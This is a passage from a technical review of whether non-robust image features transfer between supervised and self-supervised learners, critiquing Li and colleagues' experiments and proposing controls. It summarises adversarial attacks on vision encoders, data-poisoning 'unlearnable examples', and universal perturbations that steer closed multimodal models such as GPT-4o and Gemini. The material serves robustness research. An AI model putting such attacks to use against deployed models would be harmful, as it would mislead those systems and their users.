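The cross-paradigm scores for Tiny-ImageNet also don't match the paper's definition, which takes the lowest ratio. For non-robust features, the lowest ratio is the contrastive model's 0.074, but the table gives the masked autoencoder's 0.134. For robust features, the lowest is 0.691, but the table gives 0.672, which doesn't appear anywhere else in the column. The revised version repeats both scores.

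On Tiny-ImageNet, robust features do about five times as well as non-robust ones by the printed cross-paradigm scores, and about nine times as well by the corrected scores. The CIFAR-10 scores of 0.791 and 0.307 do match the definition.

### "Paradigm-wise shortcuts"

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they help under the training objective they came from but are mostly uninformative under others. They reported a similar result for non-robust features taken from self-supervised networks.

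They also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network fool networks trained with other objectives, which should rarely happen if the networks rely on different non-robust features. They trained encoders on ordinary photographs under all four paradigms, added a linear classifier to each, and attacked the classification loss. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between paradigms.

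Li and colleagues inferred that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture for transfer. The comparison between supervised and contrastive networks is the best evidence, because both were ResNets. The masked autoencoder was a transformer and the diffusion model a U-Net, so they differed from the supervised networks in both architecture and training objective. The result also fits the earlier finding that architectures learn more from a network's perturbations when that network's adversarial examples transfer to them more often.

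Another of their experiments suggests that the boundary between paradigms is gradual. They measured how far label-free attacks could lower the contrastive model's classification accuracy, which was 78.5% on clean pictures.

| What the attack tried to do | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Raise the full contrastive loss | 70.3% |
| Raise the contrastive loss, without augmentation or the projection head | 59.8% |
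| Push the encoder's output away from its original value | 33.2% |
| Raise the classification loss | 0.78% |

The projection head is a small extra network that SimCLR uses only during training. An attack that raised the full contrastive loss did little harm to classification, but simpler label-free attacks did much more harm. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute".

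Calling the features shortcuts may also overstate what the experiment found. A shortcut usually means a pattern that works in training but fails in realistic use, as a backdoor pattern does. The non-robust features here did work on natural test photographs when the learner was supervised, with a score of 0.914 in Li and colleagues' own results. The experiment supports the narrower claim that self-supervised learners gain little from pictures altered to contain a supervised network's non-robust features.

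Non-robust features don't help with every picture, even for supervised networks. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone classified 5,002 of them correctly, and the robust network alone classified 2,140 correctly. They attribute the 2,140 cases to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of one such group correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network had originally misclassified every picture in the group, so any change could only raise its score.

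### Replications and newer encoders

No one seems to have published a replication of Li and colleagues' table, although they released their code. Several groups have repeated the supervised experiments, but the ratios for self-supervised learners come from one group's training runs, with one representative method for each paradigm.

Newer encoders such as DINO and CLIP would be an obvious next test. DINO trains an encoder to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two are given different crops of the same photograph. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with their captions. A researcher could reuse the altered pictures for both, but would also have to choose captions for CLIP. Captioning a picture of a dog "a photo of a truck" would give the encoder much the same information as a label, so a good result for CLIP would suggest that self-supervised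 models fail because they lack labels.

Existing studies have instead attacked encoders trained on ordinary images. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, cite Li and colleagues' result as a reason to expect attacks to affect learning paradigms differently. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with seven self-supervised ones on ImageNet, using a linear classifier on each self-supervised encoder. The table gives average accuracy over a range of attacks.

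| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% |

Five of the seven self-supervised encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised network, but DINO lost about the same share and SwAV slightly more. All of them lost around half their accuracy. So encoders trained without labels are also sensitive to small perturbations, and the difference from supervised learning is modest.

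*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found the same weakness in another task, judging how similar pictures look. The accuracy of ordinary CLIP and DINO encoders fell to nearly zero under attack. Neither study trained an encoder on a supervised network's non-robust features, so neither directly tests Li and colleagues' ratios.

The comparison by Çağatan and colleagues suggests that SimCLR may not be typical of contrastive learning. They also tested three successive versions of MoCo, another contrastive method, which lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy under attack. Robustness therefore varied more between versions of MoCo than between contrastive and supervised learning. A different contrastive method might learn more, or less, from the non-robust set than SimCLR did.

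## Do self-supervised networks have non-robust features of their own?

Contrastive networks seem to have useful non-robust features of their own, but the evidence for masked and diffusion models is weaker. Li and colleagues extracted features from all three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. A contrastive learner trained only on the contrastive features reached at best 60% accuracy on ordinary images. Masked and diffusion learners trained on features from their own kind of model scored between 22% and 39%.

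All three kinds of encoder are easy to fool. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each encoder and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for the contrastive encoder, 2.3% for the masked one and 3.4% for the diffusion model. The classifiers therefore rely on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Some of these patterns could be quirks of a single network, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in supervised classifiers. Training a new network on the patterns can test this.

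### Extracting features without labels

Li and colleagues extracted features from self-supervised networks by replacing the feature-matching step with an objective based on each network's own training task. Below, $x$ is the picture to match, say of a truck, and $x'$ is the altered picture, which starts as either random noise or another photograph, say of a dog. The altered picture enters the new dataset with the truck's label, which only the supervised learner and the linear probes use.

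The contrastive objective makes the encoder $f$ give $x'$ an output close to that of its own truck and far from those of other pictures in the batch. In the standard form of the contrastive loss, this means minimising

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x'_i),f(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x'_i),f(x_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two outputs are and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest competitors count. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it would push the matching pair apart. This must be a misprint, since the stated aim is to align them.)

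For the masked autoencoder, the objective looks for a picture from which the network will reconstruct the truck:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert f(\Gamma(x'))-x\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\Gamma$ hides random patches and $f$ is the whole autoencoder. If the extraction succeeds, the network receives parts of an image that looks like a dog and outputs an image of a truck.

In the diffusion model's objective, $\Gamma$ adds Gaussian noise, and the model's noise estimate should match the difference between the truck and the altered picture:

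$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert f(\Gamma(x'))-(x-x')\rVert_2^2.$$

Li and colleagues fixed the amount of noise at the level they used when turning the diffusion model into a classifier.

The contrastive objective is the closest to supervised feature matching because both compare encoder outputs, while the other two objectives compare pixels. To reproduce a truck's pixels, the altered picture needs information about the truck's colour, its position and the road behind it, much of which does little to identify the class. Weak results for the sets made with these two objectives could therefore come from the extraction method. Matching encoder outputs in all cases would have been fairer.

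### What each learner gained

The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, in per cent. Guessing would score 10%.

| Source of the features | Starting picture | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Noise | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Contrastive | Photograph | 22.18 | 41.80 | 14.33 | 11.91 |
| Masked | Noise | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
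| Masked | Photograph | 14.11 | 9.29 | 32.80 | 21.78 |
| Diffusion | Noise | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |
| Diffusion | Photograph | 12.47 | 9.86 | 18.25 | 39.41 |

The 60.02% result is the best evidence that a self-supervised network has useful non-robust features. It is about three quarters of the 78.5% that Li and colleagues' contrastive model scored after ordinary training. The starting noise contained no visible objects, so the learner must have got its information from what the extraction added. For comparison, a supervised student trained on supervised features added to noise scored 45.6% in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which used different settings.

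Masked and diffusion features were weak even for learners of the same type. When extraction started from noise, masked features helped a contrastive learner almost as much as a masked one (21.65% against 22.19%). That gap is too small to show that the features work mainly within their own paradigm. The corresponding gap for photographs is much larger (9.29% against 32.80%).

On every set, the most accurate learner was of the same kind as the set's source, and Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features from self-supervised networks don't transfer between paradigms either. However, the second-best results suggest some overlap between related objectives. Li and colleagues call supervised and contrastive learning discriminative, because both train a network to tell pictures or classes apart. They call masked and diffusion learning generative, because both train it to restore damaged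 pictures. The second-best learner belongs to the same group as the source in five of the six rows, all except the masked set that started from noise.

Starting extraction from photographs instead of pure noise also had opposite effects on different learners. Contrastive learners did worse on all three sets. Contrastive training rewards any pattern that distinguishes one picture from another, so the encoder may have relied more on a visible dog than on the fainter added pattern. Masked and diffusion learners did better when the features came from their own kind of model, perhaps because pure noise teaches a network little about restoring natural pictures. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation, and the two tables of results have no error bars.

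### Own features compared with supervised ones

Among the sets that started from photographs, features from self-supervised learners' own paradigm seem to help them only slightly more than supervised features do. The improvement should be much larger if these learners did badly on supervised features because those came from a different paradigm.

A contrastive learner reached 41.8% accuracy with contrastive features and about 34% with supervised ones. The higher figure was still just 53% of its ordinary accuracy, while a supervised learner kept 91% of its ordinary accuracy with supervised features.

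For the masked learner, a relative usefulness of 0.307 means that it reached at most 30.7% accuracy with supervised features, compared with 32.8% with its own. The gain was probably more than 2.1 percentage points, because the 30.7% limit assumes 100% accuracy after ordinary training, and the learner's actual accuracy must have been lower.

The diffusion learner may even have done better with supervised features than with its own, which gave it 39.4% accuracy. Its relative usefulness for supervised features was 0.512, so they gave it more than 39.4% if its accuracy after ordinary training was above 77%. If its ordinary accuracy was 80%, supervised features would have given it 41.0%.

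Self-supervised learners do poorly even on photographs altered to contain non-robust features from self-supervised models, so a mismatch between paradigms can't fully explain their poor results.

### Do attacks work across training objectives?

Attack transfer also tests whether networks share non-robust features, and it doesn't depend on how well a learner trains on altered pictures. Li and colleagues first varied the attack's objective while keeping the network fixed. On a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-18, they perturbed pictures to raise either the classification loss or the contrastive loss, then measured both losses. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. Differences between the two networks can't explain this limited effect, because each attack was measured on the network it targeted.

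Li and colleagues' comparison of label-free attacks suggests that some of the separation comes from extra parts of contrastive training, not from the encoder's features. Removing only the augmentation or only the projection head made almost no difference. Accuracy was 70.21% and 71.09% respectively, compared with 70.31% under the full contrastive attack. The attack did more harm only when they removed both, or when they dropped the contrastive loss and pushed the encoder's output away from its original value.

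The full contrastive attack reduced accuracy by about 11% as much as a direct attack on the classification loss, and the attack that only pushed the output away reduced it by 58% as much. The remaining gap could exist even if the attacks altered the same features, because an attack that moves the encoder's output as far as possible may move it in a direction that doesn't cross a class boundary. Li and colleagues noted that transfer improves as the attack objectives become more similar.

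In Li and colleagues' other transfer experiment, attacks transferred easily between supervised architectures but poorly between paradigms. The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about features. It counts any wrong answer as a success, not only the answer that a shared feature would predict. It also reports raw accuracy, so a network that is more accurate on clean pictures can look more resistant than it is. The comparison of supervised and contrastive encoders is meant to hold the architecture fixed, but the main text describes the contrastive encoder as a ResNet-50 and the appendix describes it as a ResNet-18.

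Li and colleagues also noted that self-supervised encoders classify ordinary pictures well even though attacks transfer poorly between them and supervised networks. They took this as further evidence that the attacks exploit shortcuts. But two networks could reach similar accuracy using different predictive patterns, as Springer and colleagues argued for supervised networks. Each pattern could still be a real property of the pictures.

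### Transfer between large pretrained encoders

Later studies of larger models also find that transfer is often poor, but they don't find a clean boundary between paradigms. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 self-supervised vision transformers from seven training methods, including masked autoencoders, DINO and its successor DINOv2. The attack used no labels. It altered a picture to push the model's internal description of it away from that of the original, changing a typical colour value by about 2.5 steps out of 255.

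Attacking a small DINOv2 model cut its classification accuracy from 96.3% to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which part of the description the attack targeted. Heavy blurring left it at 94.5%. A label-free attack can thus be almost as harmful as one on the classifier itself, though it wasn't for Li and colleagues' contrastive model.

These attacks rarely worked on other models. They transferred more often between models of different sizes that shared a training method, as Li and colleagues' account would predict, but still inconsistently. All 18 models were transformers, so differences between convolutional and transformer designs can't explain the poor transfer. If two DINOv2 models of different sizes often don't share their weaknesses, a shared objective isn't enough to give networks the same non-robust features.

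Pulfer and colleagues also trained some of the models further with ImageNet labels, then tested them against attacks made on the original versions. The table gives their accuracy under these attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | No further training | LoRA training with labels | Full training with labels |
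|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full training with labels made the old perturbations mostly harmless, even though the architecture and starting weights were the same. They still worked after LoRA training, which also used labels, so how much the weights change seems to matter at least as much as whether the training uses labels.

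Attacks on CLIP provide the strongest evidence of transfer across objectives. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for universal perturbations that would each disrupt nine CLIP-type encoders not used to create them. They measured the share of clean accuracy that a perturbation destroys. The table compares their results with those of earlier methods, some of which used only supervised classifiers.

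| Networks used to make the perturbation | Average over eight datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifiers, best earlier method | 50.8% | 30.9% |
| CLIP encoder, best earlier method | 51.6% | 40.4% |
| One CLIP encoder, simple version of their method | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| Selection from 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| Selection from 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 63.4% |

On average, perturbations made with supervised classifiers disrupted CLIP about as much as those made with a single CLIP encoder. That is hard to reconcile with a strict boundary between learning paradigms. But captions often name the objects in a picture, so CLIP's training resembles supervised learning more than SimCLR's does. The perturbations were also fairly large (the limit for the study's own was 12/255). And the measure counts any loss of accuracy, even from general damage to the picture.

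Architecture mattered within CLIP as well. Perturbations made with convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on transformer ones, although they transferred better in the other direction. This doesn't fit Li and colleagues' inference that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture.

The perturbations often resembled buildings mixed with fragments of text, although CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated concepts such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the patterns resembled those images. The training data therefore influences the perturbations, even when a network associates them with different concepts than a person would.

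*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar division in detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks transferred between detectors built on CLIP, which learns from captions, and Swin, which is usually trained with labels, with a success rate of about 0.56. A detector built on DINOv2, which learns from images alone, resisted attacks made on the other two. Attacks made on the DINOv2 detector had success rates of 0.31 on CLIP and 0.28 on Swin. Captions and labels may lead networks to similar features, which would explain these results, but three encoders are too few to establish that.

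Universal perturbations can also steer commercial models that answer questions about pictures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports single perturbations that push many different pictures towards a chosen target. On pictures not used to make the perturbations, success rates were 23.7% higher for GPT-4o and 19.9% higher for Gemini 2.0 than with the strongest earlier universal method. Because these attacks are targeted, their success is better evidence of shared features than a general loss of accuracy would be.

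Such transfer isn't automatic. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that earlier attacks on multimodal models were overfitted to the network used to make them and transferred weakly to others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an image's pixels could fool other image classifiers, but changes made directly to one network's internal activations had little or no effect on other classifiers. Networks may therefore respond to the same pattern in a picture while representing it differently.

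### Perturbations that spoil training

Research on "unlearnable examples" tests how perturbations affect training itself. It aims to protect photographs by altering them slightly before publication, so that a network trained on them does badly on unaltered ones. The photographs keep their correct labels.

A common way to make pictures unlearnable is to add noise that makes each one very easy to classify, so the network learns the noise instead of the content. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu et al., 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10. The noise cut a supervised network's accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% but lowered a self-supervised SimCLR model's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Noise made for contrastive learners didn't transfer to supervised ones either.

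These results seem to support the idea of paradigm-wise shortcuts, but this kind of noise needn't resemble anything in clean pictures, so it is closer to a backdoor pattern than to a non-robust feature. Another method, adversarial poisoning, uses a trained supervised classifier to perturb each picture towards a different class. With a fixed shift of classes, the pictures are made in essentially the same way as those in the shifted-target set, but they keep their original labels, so a dog altered to look like a frog to the classifier is still labelled "dog".

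Adversarial poisoning disrupts contrastive learning. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by 16 methods, with changes limited to 8/255. They then trained a linear probe on the altered images and tested it on clean ones.

| Perturbation in the training pictures | SimCLR accuracy on clean pictures |
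|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Supervised noise that makes pictures easy to classify | 89.0% |
| Nine other methods not based on contrastive learning | 86.1% to 90.6% |
| Supervised adversarial poisoning, towards a chosen class | 48.4% |
| Supervised adversarial poisoning, away from the true class | 41.5% |
| Supervised adversarial poisoning, using several training checkpoints | 37.3% |
| Three methods based on contrastive learning | 31.4% to 48.1% |

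Adversarial perturbations from supervised networks harmed SimCLR about as much as perturbations designed for contrastive learners did. These measurements contradict Ren and colleagues' overview, which listed adversarial poisoning as ineffective against unsupervised training. The contrastive encoder is evidently sensitive to a supervised network's non-robust features, even though it never trains on the labels.

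However, an encoder can respond to a pattern that isn't useful to it. The probe might have learned that frog features mean "dog", in which case it would misclassify real frogs as dogs. Or the encoder might have represented altered and clean pictures so differently that the probe didn't work on clean ones. Wang and colleagues favoured the second explanation. Across the methods, SimCLR's accuracy fell as the differences between its representations of clean and altered data grew, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 for two measures. Checking which wrong classes the probe chose would help to distinguish the two explanations.

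Wang and colleagues also made the easy-to-classify noise work against SimCLR by generating it with the cropping and colour changes used in contrastive learning, which are stronger than those usually used in supervised learning. When they trained a supervised network with these stronger changes on classification loss alone, its contrastive loss fell too. Noise made this way lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 38.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the original noise. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) used the same idea to extend another supervised method to SimCLR. Some of the apparent difference between supervised and contrastive learning therefore comes from how researchers augment the pictures.

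Perturbations can transfer between training objectives outside image data too. *MUGEN* (2026) altered graphs, which represent objects and the links between them, to harm supervised training. The same changes reduced the performance of a masked learner and a contrastive learner, even though masking and random augmentation can disrupt the added patterns.

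## Does the failure lie in the features or in the design of the test?

The published experiments can't settle this, because self-supervised learners could have done badly on Li and colleagues' test even if non-robust features were useful to them. The most serious problem is that the altered pictures still contain ordinary photographs, so a learner without labels can train on the visible content and ignore the perturbations. The choice of architectures, perturbation limits and training settings may also have lowered some of the scores. Nobody seems to have tested these objections directly, so most of them are inferences from the published method.

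### Training on pictures without their labels

In the non-robust set, a photograph of a dog may carry a truck's non-robust features and the label "truck". The visible dog does not help a supervised learner, since dogs appear under every label, so the learner has to find something else that predicts "truck". SimCLR receives the same photograph without the label, and the photograph has been changed by at most 0.5 in $L_2$ norm. A training set of such pictures is almost the same as ordinary CIFAR-10.

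This follows from the goal of the 2019 method. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a dataset in which every feature the source network uses keeps its original correlation with the label $y$, while every other feature has zero correlation with $y$. The visible dog can therefore stay in the picture as long as it is uncorrelated with $y$, and a learner that never receives $y$ can still learn from it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network could learn good representations "from non-robust features alone", but their pictures also contain robust features such as the visible dog.

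Training the linear probe reintroduces the labels. Li and colleagues say they fitted each probe to the dataset its encoder had trained on, but they don't say which labels they used. In the 2019 pseudocode, the altered dataset stores only the assigned label, "truck" in this example. The guide to Li and colleagues' code, PKU-ML's *AdvNotRealFeatures*, describes one pipeline for training and probing and mentions no other labels. The probe therefore almost certainly had to learn "truck" from the encoder's description of something that looks like a dog. An encoder that described dogs well and ignored faint patterns would fail this test, even if it did well on ordinary photographs with an ordinary probe.

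Li and colleagues could point out that robust features passed the same test, with a contrastive score of 0.791 against 0.433 for non-robust ones. That result doesn't show how a label-free learner performs when an image's visible content disagrees with its label, because a picture altered to contain a truck's robust features looks like a truck and is labeled as one.

A better defence is that learners should pick up a truly useful feature without being told what to look for. This is reasonable to measure, but it differs from whether the feature predicts the label. A medical student may need hundreds of labelled scans to learn that a faint shadow means a tumour, but the shadow is informative whether or not the student would have noticed it unaided.

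### The linear example without labels

The earlier linear example shows how much labels can matter. In it, an attacker adds $+0.5w$ or $-0.5w$ to each picture, and a student recovers the direction $w$ by multiplying every picture by its new label and averaging the results. Without labels, the student can't use this method, but it could look for the directions in which the pictures vary most, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. The calculation that follows is hypothetical, not a published result.

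The perturbation moves every picture by 0.5 along $w$, half of them in one direction and half in the other, so it adds a variance of $0.5^2=0.25$ along $w$. If all 3,072 pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the pictures have a variance of about 0.06 in every direction before the perturbation. The total along $w$ is then about 0.31, five times as much as in any direction perpendicular to $w$. With 50,000 pictures, PCA would find a direction whose cosine with $w$ is about 0.99, which is as accurate as the student with labels.

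In real photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variation. Suppose the total variance is still about 192, but the $k$-th most variable direction has a variance of $50/k^{1.27}$. About 65 directions would then have a variance above 0.25. If the unperturbed pictures vary little along $w$, a student that kept the 20 leading directions would discard the perturbation, and one that kept 100 would retain it as a minor item among many visible patterns.

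The student with labels does equally well in both cases. The random error left after averaging the pictures depends only on their total variance, so the student can use the labels to find $w$ however much the pictures vary in other directions.

Like PCA, two of the three self-supervised methods have little to gain from small patterns. A masked autoencoder is trained to reduce the squared error of its reconstruction, and the perturbation's squared length here is at most 0.25, compared with about 192 for the whole picture, or 0.13%. Much the same applies to a diffusion model, because estimating the noise in a picture amounts to estimating the picture underneath.

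In contrastive learning, a pattern is useful if it helps to match two variants of one photograph among all the others in a batch. Its size matters less, because the method doesn't measure pixels. Li and colleagues used batches of 512, so a pattern that only indicated one of ten classes would narrow the search to about 51 pictures, whereas the visible content can usually identify the right one. Once the encoder uses the visible content, the perturbation adds little.

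This reasoning partly supports Li and colleagues. Non-robust features in ordinary photographs are faint too, so self-supervised learners may well fail to learn many of them, which would be a real difference between the paradigms. They must learn some, though, since a tiny attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary contrastive encoder to 0.2%.

### The nearest experiment with true labels

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the label problem, because they trained SimCLR on adversarially poisoned images but fitted the probe with the true labels. Accuracy on clean images still fell to 48.4%. It should have fallen much less if true labels were all that a self-supervised encoder needed.

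Two differences weaken this as evidence about Li and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues shifted every class in the same way, so the added pattern predicted the true label and could mislead the probe. In the feature-matched set, the pattern is unrelated to the visible class, so using it would not help a probe trained on true labels. Wang and colleagues' perturbations were also larger. At their full limit of 8/255 per colour value, they would add about 12 times as much variance in the linear example as a perturbation of length 0.5.

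Fitting the probe to clean images would help show whether the encoder or the probe was at fault. Wang and colleagues mention that He and colleagues (2022) did this in a study of poisoned contrastive learning.

### Different architectures for different objectives

Li and colleagues changed the architecture along with the training objective. Their masked learner was a transformer and their diffusion learner was a U-Net. The paper is inconsistent about which ResNet it used for supervised learning, but the appendix lists a ResNet-18 for both supervised and contrastive learning, and the code guide supports the appendix.

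The non-robust features came from a supervised classifier, and a student learns more from another network's perturbations when the two architectures respond to similar patterns. So the masked learner's 0.307 and the diffusion learner's 0.512 might reflect architecture as well as training objective. Dividing by each model's accuracy under ordinary training corrects for general weakness, but not for a network that handles coarse shapes well and faint textures badly.

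It would also be hard to estimate the effect of architecture in one paradigm and subtract it in another, because the effect can reverse when the training objective changes. Çağatan and colleagues found that replacing a ResNet with a vision transformer made MoCoV3, a contrastive method, less robust but made DINO more robust.

Architectural differences, such as the use of transformers or U-Nets, can't explain the contrastive result, however. The contrastive and supervised learners had the same architecture, yet they scored 0.433 and 0.914. This is the experiment's best evidence that the objective matters, though the objection about labels still applies to it, as it does to all three self-supervised learners.

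### Robust pictures could change more

Li and colleagues limited the total change to 0.5 for the non-robust sets but did not limit it for the robust ones. They also used a step size of 1.0 for the robust sets and 0.1 for the non-robust sets. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same step size for both and had not limited the total change for either.

The images in the robust sets could change until they looked like their labels, while the non-robust images had to stay close to the original photographs. This gave the robust sets an advantage that has little to do with robustness. When a self-supervised learner does better on the robust set, the reason may be that the features are robust or only that they are larger.

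In Li and colleagues' defence, the limit hardly affected supervised learning. Their supervised network kept 91% of its ordinary accuracy, about the same as in the 2019 experiment without the limit, so the pictures evidently held enough information for a learner with labels. Some limit is also inherent in the idea of a non-robust feature, which a small change must be able to reverse.

Giving both sets the limit of 0.5 wouldn't be a fair test either. An adversarially trained network barely responds to changes that small, so the "robust" pictures would keep most of their original content and carry labels that contradict it. Even supervised students might then learn little from them. Testing a range of limits would be more informative. In the linear example with realistic variances, raising the limit from 0.5 to 2 increases the added variance from 0.25 to 4, and the number of directions with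 more variance than that falls from about 65 to seven. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 2 allows an average change of about nine brightness steps per colour value, close to the 8/255 common in other studies.

The limit may have been especially strict on Tiny-ImageNet. Its pictures have 12,288 values, so a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only 1.15 brightness steps, half as much as on CIFAR-10. A limit of 1.0 would have kept the average change the same as on CIFAR-10. The supervised network's lower score on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.645, could be because some perturbations were too small, although having 200 classes also makes the task harder.

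### Augmentation and untuned training

Contrastive learning depends on stronger augmentation than supervised learning usually does. This augmentation might erase a pattern that changes each pixel by two or three brightness steps, in which case the encoder couldn't learn it.

Some non-robust patterns are sensitive to position. Zhang and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained network classified correctly and an ordinary one didn't. When they cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the photographs left this group and nearly as many new ones joined it. They also combined the fine detail of one such photograph with the coarse content of another picture. The ordinary network repeated its original mistake on only 0.17% of these hybrids, compared with 99.9% of photographs reassembled from their own detail and coarse content. The detail rarely misled the network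 outside its original setting, so cropping and resizing might also disrupt helpful patterns.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that augmentation weakens supervised perturbations but does not eliminate their effect. They made one set of perturbations with a classifier trained in the usual way and another with a classifier trained using contrastive-style augmentation. The table shows by how many percentage points each set lowered SimCLR's accuracy.

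| Dataset | SimCLR on clean pictures | Fall with ordinary perturbations | Fall with augmented perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 38.3 | 43.8 |

Allowing for augmentation made the perturbations more harmful, but most of the harm occurred without this adjustment. Li and colleagues used smaller perturbations, which augmentation might still have weakened more. Augmentation is also unlikely to explain the masked learner's score, the lowest on CIFAR-10, because masked learning relies on hiding patches and doesn't need strong colour changes.

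Training settings are another possible cause. Ilyas and colleagues chose settings for each supervised student by a grid search over 24 combinations: three learning rates, two batch sizes, with or without augmentation, and with or without a drop in the learning rate. Li and colleagues used common defaults that other researchers had developed for ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues' contrastive model seems to have been undertrained or badly tuned. It reached 78.5% on clean CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues reached 91.3%, also using SimCLR with a ResNet-18. Better settings might raise the score on non-robust features, or raise both scores and leave the ratio unchanged. But Li and colleagues didn't tune the supervised network either, and it did well. The contrastive learner also did much better on robust features with the same settings, so tuning alone is unlikely to close the gap.

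### Experiments that could decide

The easiest check would be to keep Li and colleagues' encoders and refit only the probe, using ordinary photographs with true labels. If the contrastive encoder then scored close to its usual 78.5%, its training on the non-robust set had gone well, and the original low score came from the probe's task. The encoder could still have learned everything from the visible dogs and trucks, so this result wouldn't show that the non-robust features were useful.

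A researcher could test whether the encoder learned anything from the perturbations by training a second encoder on ordinary photographs and fitting its probe to the non-robust set with the assigned labels. If the second encoder also scored about 34%, training on the perturbed pictures would have added nothing, and the published figure would measure only how strongly an ordinary contrastive encoder responds to a supervised network's perturbations.

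Starting from random noise would remove the competing photograph. Li and colleagues did this for features from self-supervised networks, and a contrastive learner reached 60% on features from a contrastive network. They also list settings for a non-robust CIFAR-10 set made from noise, but their scores for supervised features come from sets that started from photographs. A fair comparison would include a supervised learner trained on images that also started from noise, since Ilyas and colleagues' student reached only 45.6% when trained on such images.

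The table shows what each change would tell us.

| Change to the experiment | Result that would point to the design | Result that would favour Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with true labels on ordinary photographs | Accuracy close to an ordinary encoder's | Accuracy stays low, so the labels weren't the only problem |
| Supervised features added to noise | Self-supervised learners come close to the supervised one | Only the supervised learner does well |
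| One architecture for all four objectives | The masked and diffusion scores rise towards the supervised one | The gaps remain |
| The same range of limits for robust and non-robust sets | The gap shrinks when the changes are equally large | Robust features do better at every limit where supervised learners can use both |
| SimCLR with milder augmentation | Its relative usefulness rises | Its relative usefulness stays near 0.43 |

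A vision transformer would be a natural choice for the shared architecture because it can be trained with all four objectives. A smaller first step would be to train the small transformer and the U-Net with labels on the existing non-robust set. If both kept about 90% of their ordinary accuracy, architecture could hardly explain why the masked and diffusion learners did badly.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the encoder's weights as well as the final layer, would show whether a linear probe is too limited to read out what the encoder has learned. But fine-tuning on the assigned labels is supervised learning, which already succeeds from random starting weights. The test should therefore compare an encoder pretrained on the non-robust set with one pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the first learned the assigned labels faster, or from fewer examples, its pretraining must have picked up something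 from the perturbations.

No one appears to have published any of these controls for Li and colleagues' experiment. An earlier paper, *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), tested a way of training contrastive encoders that modifies the encoder's internal features instead of the pixels. This improved the representation of robust features and had no significant effect on non-robust ones. The experiment compares two ways of training a contrastive encoder, so it does not explain the difference between contrastive and supervised learning.

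PKU-ML provides the altered datasets, trained weights and a script for the full evaluation, so refitting the probes for the controls would take a small fraction of the original computation.

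## Are non-robust features a property of the data distribution?

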